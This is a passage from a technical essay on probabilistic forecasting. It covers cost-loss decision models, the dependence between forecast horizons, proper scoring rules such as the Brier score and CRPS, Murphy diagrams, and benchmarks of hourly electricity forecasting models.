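The point forecast leads to the right decisions for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, because in a symmetric distribution the mean exceeds 1 exactly when the chance of exceeding 1 is above 50%. Comparing a point forecast with a threshold therefore treats every user as if their ratio were 0.5. For the user with a ratio of 0.25, this wrongly leaves hours 7 to 16 unprotected. If protection costs 1 per hour and the loss is 4, protecting those ten hours would cost 10, while the average loss without protection is 14.0.

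The ratios Richardson lists from real decisions are mostly far below 0.5, including 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For users with such low ratios, the event may be common enough that they protect by default, and a forecast helps by showing when they can safely stop. Suppose the meter reads 0 instead of 2 and a user has the road-gritting ratio of 0.125. The chance of exceeding 1 stays below 12.5% for the first six hours, so the user can skip protection for those hours but should protect from hour 7 on. A user relying on climatology would protect throughout, while one relying on the point forecast, which is 0 at every horizon, would never protect.

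A forecaster who knew a user's ratio could do this calculation and send a yes or no. But a public forecast has many users with different ratios, so a single yes or no can't suit them all. A probability lets each user apply their own threshold.

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. If events given a 30% chance happen only 15% of the time, a user with a ratio of 0.25 will protect too often. Richardson notes that a forecaster can usually correct such errors by relabelling the probabilities to match past frequencies. The model also assumes that users can put a number on their losses and care only about the long-run average. Richardson extends it to users who would find one large loss especially damaging by measuring outcomes in utility instead of money.

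### When the question covers a whole period

The cost-loss calculation treats each hour as a separate choice. Suppose instead that an engineer must decide whether to book a standby crew for a whole day, and the power network has a 5% chance of overload in each of the 24 hours. The engineer needs the chance of at least one overload, which depends on how the overloads are spread across the hours. If every overload lasts the whole day, that chance is 5%. If they are spread out as evenly as possible, it is 100%, with one overloaded hour on four days in five and two on the fifth. If the hours are independent, it is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%.

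All three cases have the same hourly probabilities and the same average of 1.2 overloaded hours a day. The hourly probabilities would be enough for an engineer who paid a fixed sum for each overloaded hour, but not for the one booking a crew, because the chance of at least one overload that day could still be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

The hourly meter has the same problem. Starting from a reading of 2, its average over the next 24 hours has a 31% chance of exceeding 1. Someone who had all 24 hourly distributions exactly right but treated the hours as independent would estimate 5%. High hours in this series tend to follow one another, whereas independent highs and lows would mostly cancel out. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 would protect at 31% but not at 5%.

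Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that this limit is general. They use Sklar's theorem, which splits any joint distribution into the separate distribution of each value and a copula, a function that describes how the values move together. The same separate distributions are compatible with infinitely many copulas. The proof compares the two extremes, in which two values always rise together or always move in opposite directions, and these give different probabilities for events that depend on both values.

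Suppose an investor's return on each of two days is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of losing more than 3 over the two days is 6.7% if the returns always match, 1.7% if they are independent, and zero if one always cancels the other. Improving the forecast for each day separately would not show which case applies.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues distinguish four forms of forecast: points, quantiles, parametric distributions for each step, and sampled paths. The other three forms can be calculated from a large set of sampled paths, but constructing paths from the other forms requires an assumption about dependence between steps. Perez-Diaz and colleagues also match the forms to six common tasks. The table lists the simplest form that is enough for each task without further assumptions.

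| Task | Example | Simplest sufficient form |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each step | Range for a furnace's temperature each minute | Quantiles |
| Band for the whole period | Range that will contain a server's load all day, with 95% probability | Paths |
| Probability of an event over the period | Chance that a portfolio loses over 5% in a week | Paths |
| First crossing, or time spent beyond a threshold | When a machine's vibration will first pass its safety limit | Paths |
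| Total over a period | Demand in a holiday week | Means for the expected total, paths for its distribution |
| Scenarios | Plausible passenger loads for testing a metro line | Paths |

The expected total is the sum of the expected values for each step, even when the steps depend on each other. But the 90% quantile of a week's demand is not the sum of the seven daily 90% quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise that scores for single steps are sufficient for totals, but this is true only for the expected total. A retailer who wants a 90% chance of not running out during the week needs the distribution of the week's total demand.

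Their survey covers 53 time-series models published up to October 2025. By their classification, 28 give only points, 7 give parametric distributions, 7 give quantiles and 11 give paths. The first two groups are the two-thirds mentioned earlier. Leading models have since moved from points mostly to quantiles. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3 and Toto-2.0 as models that forecast quantiles for each step but do not specify the dependence between steps.

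Even a perfect forecast of one future hour can be a poor substitute for a forecast of the whole path. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (Khojaste, Pritchard and Zakeri, 2026) models an operator in New England who covers the gaps left by offshore wind with thermal power plants, and who can raise or lower the plants' output by only one level per hour. Demand net of wind takes one of four states, from low to high for the time of day and year. Knowing only the state one hour ahead cut annual costs by 8.07%, while knowing only the state six hours ahead cut them by 2.28%.

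The later forecast was just as accurate, but the operator's present choice affects the next hour, and knowing the state in six hours does little to predict that hour. An operator who could see all six hours would save at least as much as one who could see only the next hour. The percentages depend on the plant's delay and on the model's costs, in which a unit of unmet demand costs 30 times as much as holding a unit of capacity.

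### Rebuilding paths from separate forecasts

Forecasts for single hours don't determine how the hours depend on each other, so a user who wants paths can estimate that dependence from past data. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) do this with a copula in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*. For each path, their method draws one normally distributed number per hour, with neighbouring hours correlated. It converts each number to a probability level, such as 0.8, and takes the value at that level from the hour's forecast distribution. This adds dependence between hours without changing the distribution for any single hour. The usual alternative is to have a model sample one hour, feed the value back in and sample the next, which is orders of magnitude slower and lets errors build up along the path.

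In the hourly series, even a rough copula that assumes a correlation of $0.9^k$ between hours $k$ apart gives a 32% chance that the 24-hour average exceeds 1, close to the correct 31%.

Results on real series are similar. In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from three models on 14 tasks and changed only how the values at each step were joined into paths, not the values themselves. A copula with persistence estimated from each series' history improved a score of dependence over time by about 20% compared with joining the steps independently. Assuming the same high persistence for every series achieved much of that gain. The improvement on a score for the paths as a whole was under 3%. Choi and colleagues warn that the method relies on past dependence continuing, and that better scores don't establish better decisions.

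Yao and colleagues compared this kind of repair with PathFM, their model that generates whole paths directly. On 94 tasks, they scored the paths as well as their totals, their peaks and when they first crossed a threshold. PathFM scored 0.546 overall, and TimesFM-3, with dependence estimated from each series' history, scored 0.545. The difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest when the history contained only 64 steps, which leaves little data for estimating dependence. When a series has a long, stable history, the per-step form of most current models is thus less of an obstacle than one might expect from the impossibility proof.

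### Turning a point forecast into a distribution

One objection to much of this is that users may need only a good point forecast and a record of its past errors, since a forecaster can use such a record to turn any point forecast into a distribution.

Four common methods turn a point forecast into a probabilistic one. Historical simulation adds the spread of past errors to the new forecast. If 10% of past errors were below −3, the 10% quantile is the forecast minus 3. Conformal prediction usually ignores the sign of the errors and builds a symmetric interval wide enough to have contained, say, 90% of past outcomes. Quantile regression fits a separate line for each quantile, so the spread can vary with the size of the forecast. GARCH, a model from finance, lets the size of the errors change over time, so large recent errors widen the next distribution.

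Historical simulation gives the correct distribution for the hourly meter because, at any given horizon, the errors of the best point forecast always have the same distribution. Adding past 12-hour errors to the 12-hour forecast would give the user the correct 33% chance of exceeding 1. The errors must come from the same horizon as the forecast. Using one-hour errors at 12 hours would give a 16% chance, and the user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 would stop protecting too early.

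Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, tested all four methods on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 competition, 1 to 12 months ahead. They started from the point forecasts of three standard statistical models and scored the results with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the outcome. Averaged over horizons, every version improved on the normal distributions that the forecasting software provides, by between 0.02% and 4.6%. Organisations that have only point forecasts can therefore add usable distributions with little extra work, although the more complex methods gain little over a normal curve.

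For longer horizons, Zaborowski and colleagues took the shape of the distribution from one-month errors and widened it using each model's formula for how uncertainty grows, so the long-range results also depend on that formula. Some of the GARCH versions did worse than the software's distributions at these horizons.

Converting a point forecast into probabilities with its past errors fails when the uncertainty changes in ways those errors don't track. The series from the previous section alternates between calm and turbulent periods, and its best point forecast is always 0. Pooling all past errors gives a constant 3.3% chance of exceeding 2, but the true chance is almost zero in calm periods and 6.5% in turbulent ones. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 would therefore never protect, even though they should in turbulent periods. GARCH could recover some of this difference because it raises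 its variance estimate after large errors, but it can't predict a turbulent period that only outside information would reveal. Pooling also misstates the probabilities when the forecast distribution has two peaks on some dates and one on others.

Rare events may be missing from the record of past errors. An event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 300 independent errors. Conditions may also change, so that past errors no longer resemble future ones. Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a series with a trend can violate this. Adding errors separately to each hour loses the dependence between hours, which matters for questions about whole periods, but a forecaster could keep it by reusing complete sequences of past errors.

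A conformal interval also leaves out probabilities that many users need. Perez-Diaz and colleagues stress that it guarantees how often outcomes fall inside it, not the probability of a particular event. If a 90% interval runs from 10 to 20, the chance of exceeding 20 could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, depending on how the misses split between the two sides. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 couldn't tell whether to act. Zaborowski and colleagues had to assume symmetric errors to turn such intervals into quantiles.

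Some users need only an interval. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers a cautious user who wants a guarantee that the result will reach some level with, say, 95% probability, rather than the best average result. It proves that this user's best policy is to take a suitable set of likely outcomes and choose the action whose worst result within that set is best. A ferry captain following this policy would load as much as is safe for every wave height in the set, regardless of how likely each height is. The most useful guarantee requires a set built around the user's own losses, so a standard interval may lead to more caution than necessary.

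In weather forecasting, ECMWF runs both a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble, and forecasters can "dress" the single forecast with a distribution based on its past errors. Palmer and Richardson report that dressing makes the single forecast more valuable for protect-or-not decisions, but that the ensemble is still better in the medium range, several days ahead. One likely reason is that the ensemble's spread can be wider on uncertain days than on predictable ones, while average past errors give both the same spread.

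## Theory: scoring a forecast by the decisions it serves

Probabilities are harder to score than single numbers. If a forecaster gives the meter a 33% chance of exceeding 1 and it does exceed 1, the forecast was neither right nor wrong, so a score for probabilities is informative only as an average over many forecasts. Each score also depends on an assumption about who uses the forecasts and how much their mistakes harm them.

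### Scores for events, categories and quantities

The Brier score applies to events that either happen or don't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, $(q - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 33% scores 0.45 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the average score is

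$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when $q = p$, so the Brier score is proper, like log loss. From a meter reading of 2, the true chance of exceeding 1 in twelve hours is 33%. A forecaster who gives that probability has an average Brier score of 0.22, while one who gives the long-run 16% averages 0.25. One who treats the point forecast of 0.56 as a definite "no" gives 0% and averages 0.33.

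Absolute error, $|q - y|$, has the opposite effect. In the same case, a forecaster who states 33% has an average error of 0.44, while one who states 0% averages 0.33. The best report is 0% when the true chance is below half and 100% when it is above. A point forecast of a quantity leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. Someone who forecasts 1.06 for the meter gets the same absolute error whether they expect to miss by 0.4 or by 2.

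For ordered categories, such as NOAA's thirds, forecasters use the ranked probability score (RPS):

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (P_k - O_k)^2.$$

Here $P_k$ is the forecast probability of category $k$ or any lower one, and $O_k$ is 1 if the outcome falls in that range and 0 otherwise. Because these probabilities are cumulative, the score takes account of near misses. Suppose a month turns out cold, and two forecasters both gave that a 20% chance. The one who put 60% on near-normal gets 0.68, and the one who put 60% on warm gets 1.00. Log loss would give both the same score.

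The October outlook from the first section gave 26.7% to cool, 33.3% to near-normal and 40% to warm. Its RPS is 0.43 if the month is warm, 0.23 if it is near normal and 0.70 if it is cool. The climatological forecast of "equal chances" would score 0.56, 0.22 and 0.56. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is one minus the ratio of the forecast's average RPS to that of climatology. If the outlook's probabilities are exactly right, the average RPS is 0.436 for the outlook and 0.444 for climatology, so the RPSS is only 0.02. A calibrated forecast that shifts the odds only modestly can't score much higher on average, so a low RPSS at long range may reflect limited predictability.

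The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to a full distribution $F$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. Suppose three ensemble runs give 10, 12 and 17 °C and the temperature turns out to be 16 °C. The runs miss by 3.67 °C on average. Half the average difference between two runs, counting each run paired with itself, is 1.56 °C, so the CRPS is 2.11 °C. For a point forecast the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error, which is 3 °C for the ensemble mean of 13 °C.

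A small ensemble scores worse than a large one from the same distribution. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe a "fair" version of the score that removes this penalty on average by leaving out comparisons of a run with itself. They use it to train Google DeepMind's weather model FGN with only two samples at a time.

CRPS puts point and probabilistic forecasts on one scale, and in the hourly series their scores diverge quickly. Averaged over starting readings, climatology has a CRPS of 0.56 at every horizon. The ideal distribution scores 0.25 at one hour and 0.54 at twelve, so it always beats climatology, though only slightly by twelve hours. The best point forecast scores 0.35 at one hour but 0.60 at four, already worse than climatology. This comparison is harsh on the point forecast, because CRPS scores it as a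 certainty and because point forecasts are usually compared with other point forecasts. It is still the relevant comparison for a user who would otherwise plan with the long-run distribution.

### Decisions as scores

Suppose a user always takes the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, and we score the forecaster by the cost the user then incurs. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such score is proper. If the true chance of an event is 33%, the action the user takes at a forecast of 33% has the lowest average cost, so stating any other probability cannot lower it. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) applies the same result to full distributions and any bounded cost function. The score for a single user is usually not strictly proper, though. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 protects at both 33% and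 90%, so a forecaster who exaggerates 33% to 90% gets the same score.

Averaging over many users brings back the familiar scores. Set the avoidable loss at 1 and measure each user's regret, which is their cost beyond that of someone who knew the outcome. A user with ratio $c$ who protects needlessly regrets $c$. One who fails to protect regrets $1-c$, because they lost 1 and could have paid $c$. Now suppose the forecaster gave 33% and the event happened. Users with ratios below 0.33 protected and have no regret, a user with ratio 0.5 regrets 0.5, and one with ratio 0.8 regrets 0.2. The average over all ratios from 0 to 1 is

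$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}.$$

If the event doesn't happen, the average regret is $q^2/2$. In both cases, the Brier score is twice the average regret of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general form of this result, which dates from the 1960s: every proper score for a yes/no event is an average of regrets over cost-loss ratios, and the scores differ only in their weights. The paper also shows that CRPS is the Brier score for staying at or below a threshold, integrated over all thresholds. In effect, CRPS covers users at every threshold and every ratio, and a fruit grower who must act at 0 °C gets no more weight than someone who must act at 9 °C. The RPS for NOAA's thirds covers users at only two thresholds, so it gives no weight to anyone concerned with the coldest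 tenth of winters.

### Hidden weights and calibration error

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask which scores rank forecasts in the same order as users' average costs. They call a score decision-aligned for a family of decisions if, for some fixed weighting of those decisions, the score and the average cost rank any two sets of forecasts the same way, including ties. Three common scores are decision-aligned for yes/no decisions.

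| Score | Weight on cost-loss ratio $c$ | Users it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Constant | All ratios equally |
| Log loss | $1/(c(1-c))$ | Ratios near 0 and 1 |
| Accuracy (share of correct yes/no calls) | Everything at $c = 0.5$ | Users for whom both errors cost the same |

The real-world cost-loss ratios that Richardson lists are all 0.125 or lower. Log loss gives users with ratios between 0.02 and 0.125 as much weight as users with ratios between 0.5 and 0.875. The Brier score gives the first group less than a third of the weight it gives the second.

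Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. That is easy to accept for accuracy. For the Brier score, it depends on their treating an even spread of users as a fault, which is reasonable for frost protection but less so when the forecaster knows nothing about the users.

Calibration error fails the test altogether. Suppose rain falls on 30 of 100 days. A climatologist forecasts 30% every day and has no calibration error. A meteorologist forecasts 60% on 40 days, of which 28 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 2 are wet. It rained on 70% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the meteorologist's average calibration error is 0.08. But a user with a ratio of 0.5 loses 30 by following the climatologist, since they never protect, and only 22 by following the meteorologist (20 for protection and 2 in losses). With a ratio of 0.2, the costs are 20 and 10. No user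 does worse with the meteorologist, whatever their ratio.

Schneider and colleagues prove in general that, when decisions are independent, no weighting of users can reconcile total cost with calibration error. Changing one day's forecast changes the total cost by an amount that doesn't depend on the other days, but its effect on calibration error does depend on them, because that error compares groups of forecasts with groups of outcomes.

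Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 loses at most four times the total calibration error by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. Low calibration error therefore limits the harm a forecast can do, but we can't use it to determine which of two forecasts is more helpful.

For forecasts of quantities, Schneider and colleagues consider a user who either acts on the predicted mean or pays a fixed price to refer the case to an expert. The user should refer the case when the predicted variance exceeds the price. Mean squared error ignores the variance, so it matches only users who would never refer a case. They also consider picking the best few items from a long list. None of the usual scores is aligned with this task, because the scores count every item and the user's payoff depends only on those picked.

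They propose instead choosing a family of decisions and a plausible weighting of its users, then scoring forecasts by the weighted average cost. For frost protection, most of the weight could go on ratios below 0.15. Such a score is always proper and aligned by construction, but only with the decisions it was built for, so they recommend using several. The choice of weights is open to dispute too, although in their tests the scores still tracked users' costs when they severely distorted the weights. In their trial on bids in an electricity market, the new scores did best, but their typical rank correlation with actual profits was only 0.16.

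### The value of a forecast to each user

One can also look at users separately instead of averaging over them. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which an event happens on half of all days. A bold forecaster states 0% or 100% each day and is right 80% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.20. Always stating the base rate of 50% gives a worse score, 0.25. But the table, which puts their example in cost-loss terms, shows that some users would do better with the base rate than with the bold forecasts.

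| Cost-loss ratio | Average regret, base rate | Average regret, bold forecaster | Relative economic value of bold forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| All ratios, evenly spread | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last column is a measure that Richardson developed for ECMWF's ensemble around 2000. Relative economic value is the share of the possible saving over climatology that a forecast delivers to a given user:

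$$V = \frac{E_{\text{climatology}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climatology}} - E_{\text{perfect}}},$$

where each $E$ is the user's average expense. A value of 1 means the user does as well as with perfect foresight, 0 means the forecast adds nothing to the long-run frequency, and a negative value means the user should have ignored it. The greatest value goes to users whose ratio equals the event's long-run frequency. For yes/no forecasts, Richardson shows that it equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, here 0.8 − 0.2. The bottom row is the Brier skill score, which equals the total saving of evenly spread users divided by their total possible saving.

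The bold forecaster could fix this by changing the stated probabilities. The event happens 80% of the time after a forecast of "100%" and 20% of the time after a forecast of "0%", so stating 80% and 20% instead would lower the Brier score to 0.16. Users with ratios below 0.2 would then always protect and those with ratios above 0.8 never would, as they would with the base rate, and nobody would be worse off.

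Richardson evaluated ECMWF forecasts, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. Forecasts from the single unperturbed run had a value of about 0.4 for users with cost–loss ratios near 0.3, but none for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities were worth more to every user and had value over a much wider range of ratios.

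The horizon at which forecasts lose their skill can also depend on the score. For forecasts of unusually high pressure patterns in spring 2002, the ensemble's Brier skill vanished after day 8, but its ROC skill score stayed above 40% through day 10. The ROC skill score measures how well the probabilities separate occasions when the event happened from those when it didn't, even if the probabilities are not calibrated. For heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the Brier skill score at day 5 was 0.06, while the value for the best-served users was about 0.6. Almost all of that value went to users with low cost-loss ratios, who are a small share of users if ratios are spread evenly. Richardson treats the two skill scores as rough lower and upper bounds on a forecast's value.

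These are potential values, which assume that users know the best probability at which to act. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that actual value may be lower if users set that threshold from too small a sample, if conditions change, or if the probabilities are unreliable.

Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average regret against the cost-loss ratio and call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. In the example above, the bold forecaster's curve is a flat line at 0.10. The base rate's curve is a tent that rises to 0.25 in the middle, and the two curves cross at 0.2 and 0.8. The area under each curve is half the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the user and may differ between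 proper scores.

The same diagram works for point forecasts of a mean or a quantile, with a decision threshold on the horizontal axis in place of the cost-loss ratio. For the mean, the threshold is the price of an investment with an uncertain return, and the user invests if the forecast return exceeds the price. Forecasts of three or more categories have no comparably simple set of basic decisions, so one curve can't cover every user.

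Ehm and colleagues applied the diagrams to real forecasts. In 186 quarters of forecasts of US recession in the current quarter, a survey of professional forecasters had lower regret at every ratio than a statistical model based on interest rates, though the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain only at low ratios. The professionals had fresher information about the current quarter, and the model did relatively better at longer horizons. For inflation, the professionals' curve crossed that of a survey of consumers, with the professionals doing better at low inflation thresholds and the consumers at high ones. With 129 quarters of data, these differences could all have been due to chance.

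A diagram can also help us compromise by averaging regret over only a plausible range of ratios. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, in response to critics in medicine who object that the Brier score averages over ratios no doctor would consider. Over ratios from 0.05 to 0.2, the bold forecaster's average regret is still 0.10, but the base rate's is 0.0625, so the ranking reverses.

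### Expected costs and incurred costs

Users also need to know in advance what their decisions will cost, especially at long horizons, where the outcome may arrive years after the budget is set. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls forecasts decision-calibrated for a group of users if the average cost computed from the forecasts matches the average cost incurred, for every user in the group and every decision rule that someone in the group would follow.

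A user with a ratio of 0.5 who follows the meteorologist protects on 40 days, at a cost of 20, and expects losses on 10% of the other 60 days, for an expected total of 26. The actual cost is 22. The climatologist's users expect to lose 30 and do lose 30, so they have no such gap, but they pay more. Raeth and Ludwig therefore report both the gap and the actual cost.

A user whose expected and actual losses match may still be making a mistake. With a ratio of 0.65, a user who follows the meteorologist never protects, expects to lose 24 + 6 = 30 and loses exactly 30. Protecting on the days with a 60% forecast would have reduced the loss to 28, although the forecasts implied a loss of 32. Checking the rules of other users in the group reveals this error, which checking only the user's own rule misses. Zhao and colleagues prove that when expected and actual losses match for every rule in the group,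 no other rule in the group would have given the user a smaller loss than their own.

Decision calibration is meant for cases such as a company that sells one skin-disease model to many hospitals with different treatments and costs. Calibrating the full set of class probabilities would take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of diseases. Decision calibration takes far less data if each hospital chooses among a limited number of actions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can still be prohibitive, even with two actions. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, not for each individual patient.

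### Forecasts that arrive too late

A forecast can help with a decision only if it is available before the decision is made. Suppose a standby crew for the hourly meter needs six hours' notice, so that only forecasts at least six hours ahead can affect whether to call it. The best point forecasts reduce the squared error by 33% on average over hours 1 to 12, but by only 16% over hours 6 to 12, so the average over all horizons overstates the improvement relevant to this decision.

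Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a score with a weight for each horizon, chosen to suit the decision. One can leave the umbrella decision until the last minute, but the organiser of an outdoor event has to commit much earlier. Their score also counts the cost of revisions:

$$\text{score} = \text{inaccuracy} + \lambda \times \text{instability}.$$

Inaccuracy is measured by a version of CRPS that covers several horizons at once, and instability is the distance between successive forecast distributions for the same dates. The user sets $\lambda$. In the paper's example, a planner sees June demand forecast at 10,000 units in January, 14,000 in February and 9,500 in March. If the planner orders in February and can't cancel, the March revision is expensive.

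They used the score to train a simple seasonal model on the 414 hourly series of the M4 competition. Compared with the usual training for one-step accuracy, forecasts for the same hour varied 15.8% less as the hour approached. The squared error rose by 3.9% one hour ahead but fell at horizons of three hours or more, by up to about 6% at 9 to 12 hours. The new training also covered all horizons at once, so the penalty on revisions may not have contributed to the gain in accuracy.

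That penalty makes the score improper. For a single yes/no event, the formula reduces to $(q-y)^2 + \lambda(q-q_0)^2$, where $q_0$ is the previous forecast. If yesterday's forecast was 30% and new evidence puts the chance at 70%, a forecaster with $\lambda = 1$ gets the best average score by stating 50%. That would mislead a user who can change plans at no cost. It seems better to publish the 70% and let the planner, who knows what a cancelled order costs, decide whether to act on the change.

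### One score or a score for each use

One reason to use a single general score is that it allows forecasts to be compared over time. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, tracks ECMWF's progress by the lead time at which the CRPS skill for temperature about 1.5 km up falls to 25%. By this measure, forecasts for 9 to 10 days ahead are now as good as those for 4 to 5 days ahead once were. A score that changed with each customer's costs couldn't support such a comparison. A general score also doesn't require knowing those costs, and Ehm and colleagues point out that weather services have countless users, whose costs may be unknown or confidential.

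A score built for one user can also fit that user too closely. The forecaster can be careless about probabilities on either side of the user's threshold, yet that threshold may move, as a hospital's might when a new treatment arrives. Such a score also uses the data less efficiently. For a user with a ratio of 0.25, two forecasters' scores differ only when one forecasts above 25% and the other below. Long-range forecasts have few outcomes, so this may leave almost nothing to compare.

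However, a good general score doesn't guarantee that a forecast serves every user well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper score, some forecasts match the base rate on that score but leave at least one user substantially worse off than the base rate would. They suggest instead measuring the largest regret of any user, which they call U-calibration error. A forecaster can keep this error low without knowing who the users are, but a low error only limits how badly any user can do and doesn't show which forecast is best for a particular user.

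General improvements may also fail to help the users with most at stake. FGN had a better CRPS than its predecessor, GenCast, on 99.9% of the variables and lead times that Alet and colleagues tested, but its relative economic value for extreme heat only matched GenCast's.

In most cases, how much the forecaster knows about users' costs should determine how to score a forecast. A forecaster with one customer can agree on the exact cost function beforehand, as the economist Andrew Patton recommends. A forecaster who knows only that most users have low cost-loss ratios can average over that range, and one who knows nothing about users' costs can publish the whole Murphy diagram next to a general score. Common practice in machine learning is different. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the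 most common measure for yes/no predictions, which amounts to assuming that every user has a cost-loss ratio of 0.5.

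## Experiments on hourly series: how point accuracy changes with the horizon

The theory gives little reason to expect the pattern often claimed for hourly data, in which point forecasts are accurate up to some horizon, perhaps a day, and then collapse. In the hourly meter series, the explained variance of the best point forecast shrinks gradually to almost nothing within a day. Real series might behave differently, because they have daily cycles that the meter series lacks or because a model fails at long range. We can check this with several benchmarks published in 2026 that measured point accuracy at more than one horizon on hourly or finer data.

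### A week of household electricity

*An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) compares nine neural networks on the hourly electricity use of 560 London households over about fourteen months from January 2013. The networks were trained on the first 80% of the period and tested on the last 10%. Each forecast the next 24, 96 or 168 hours from a stretch of past readings. The table gives the results for Crossformer, one of the better networks, when its input was the previous week of readings.

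| Hours forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Explained variance | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 | 0.136 | 0.194 | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| 1 to 96 | 0.144 | 0.202 | 0.638 | 0.799 |
| 1 to 168 | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.625 | 0.791 |

Lengthening the horizon from a day to a week raised the squared error by 11% and the absolute error by 6%. The other networks behaved almost identically. For any two of them, the chance that the first had the larger error on a randomly chosen test window was between 47% and 53%.

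The amount of history mattered more than the horizon. Crossformer had a higher squared error when forecasting the next day from 24 hours of history (0.165) than when forecasting the next week from a week of history (0.151).

These explained variances are far higher than those of the meter series, but the two aren't comparable, because these measure the forecasts against a single average over all households and hours. A forecaster who knew only which households use more electricity, and that most people cook in the evening, would already explain a good part of the variance. DelSole and Tippett would count that knowledge as climatology. It is as useful for next week as for tomorrow, which probably explains why the explained variances fall so slowly with the horizon. In the meter series, which has no such routine, the explained variance averages 0.18 over the first 24 hours and only 0.025 over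 168.

A comparison with simple baselines would help separate the two, but Kavoosighafi and colleagues tabulate the London baselines only for the next 24 hours. Over that day, repeating the previous day's readings gave a squared error of 0.240, and SARIMA, a standard statistical model with a daily cycle, gave 0.196. Crossformer, with the same one day of history, gave 0.165, a skill of 0.31 against the first and 0.16 against the second. Its skill against these baselines a week ahead is unknown.

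On a second dataset of 73 American households, with readings every 15 minutes, both baselines did worse than a constant forecast of the average. The networks also differed more from each other on this dataset as the horizon grew, so the London result may be partly due to how regular the London data are.

### Scores that average over the horizon

The "168-hour" score in the table is the average error over hours 1 to 168, not the error at hour 168. Because the early hours are easier to forecast, this average understates the error in the late ones. If the average error is 0.144 over the first 96 hours and 0.151 over all 168, it must be about 0.160 over the last 72, with an explained variance of about 0.61. This is approximate, because a separate network made each set of forecasts, but it suggests that accuracy five to seven days ahead was still close to that of the first day.

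Most research on long-horizon forecasting uses averages of this kind. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) traces the practice to Informer, a neural network whose evaluation became the template for the field. In that template, models forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and the errors are averaged over the whole window. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) uses the same evaluation on most of its long-term datasets.

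The averages can mislead in either direction. In the meter series, the best possible forecast explains an average of 2.5% of the variance over 168 hours, but nearly all of that comes from the first day, so the average overstates skill a week ahead. Averages can also understate a rise in error. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) gives results for a simple linear model, N-Linear, on readings taken every 15 minutes from an electricity transformer. Its squared error is 0.175 over 96 steps, 0.248 over 336 and 0.282 over 720. The last 384 steps must therefore average about 0.31, roughly 10% more than the average over all 720.

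The same arithmetic is more revealing on hourly data. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) lists the average errors of the FilterTS model on four standard hourly datasets. The table splits these averages into successive blocks of hours.

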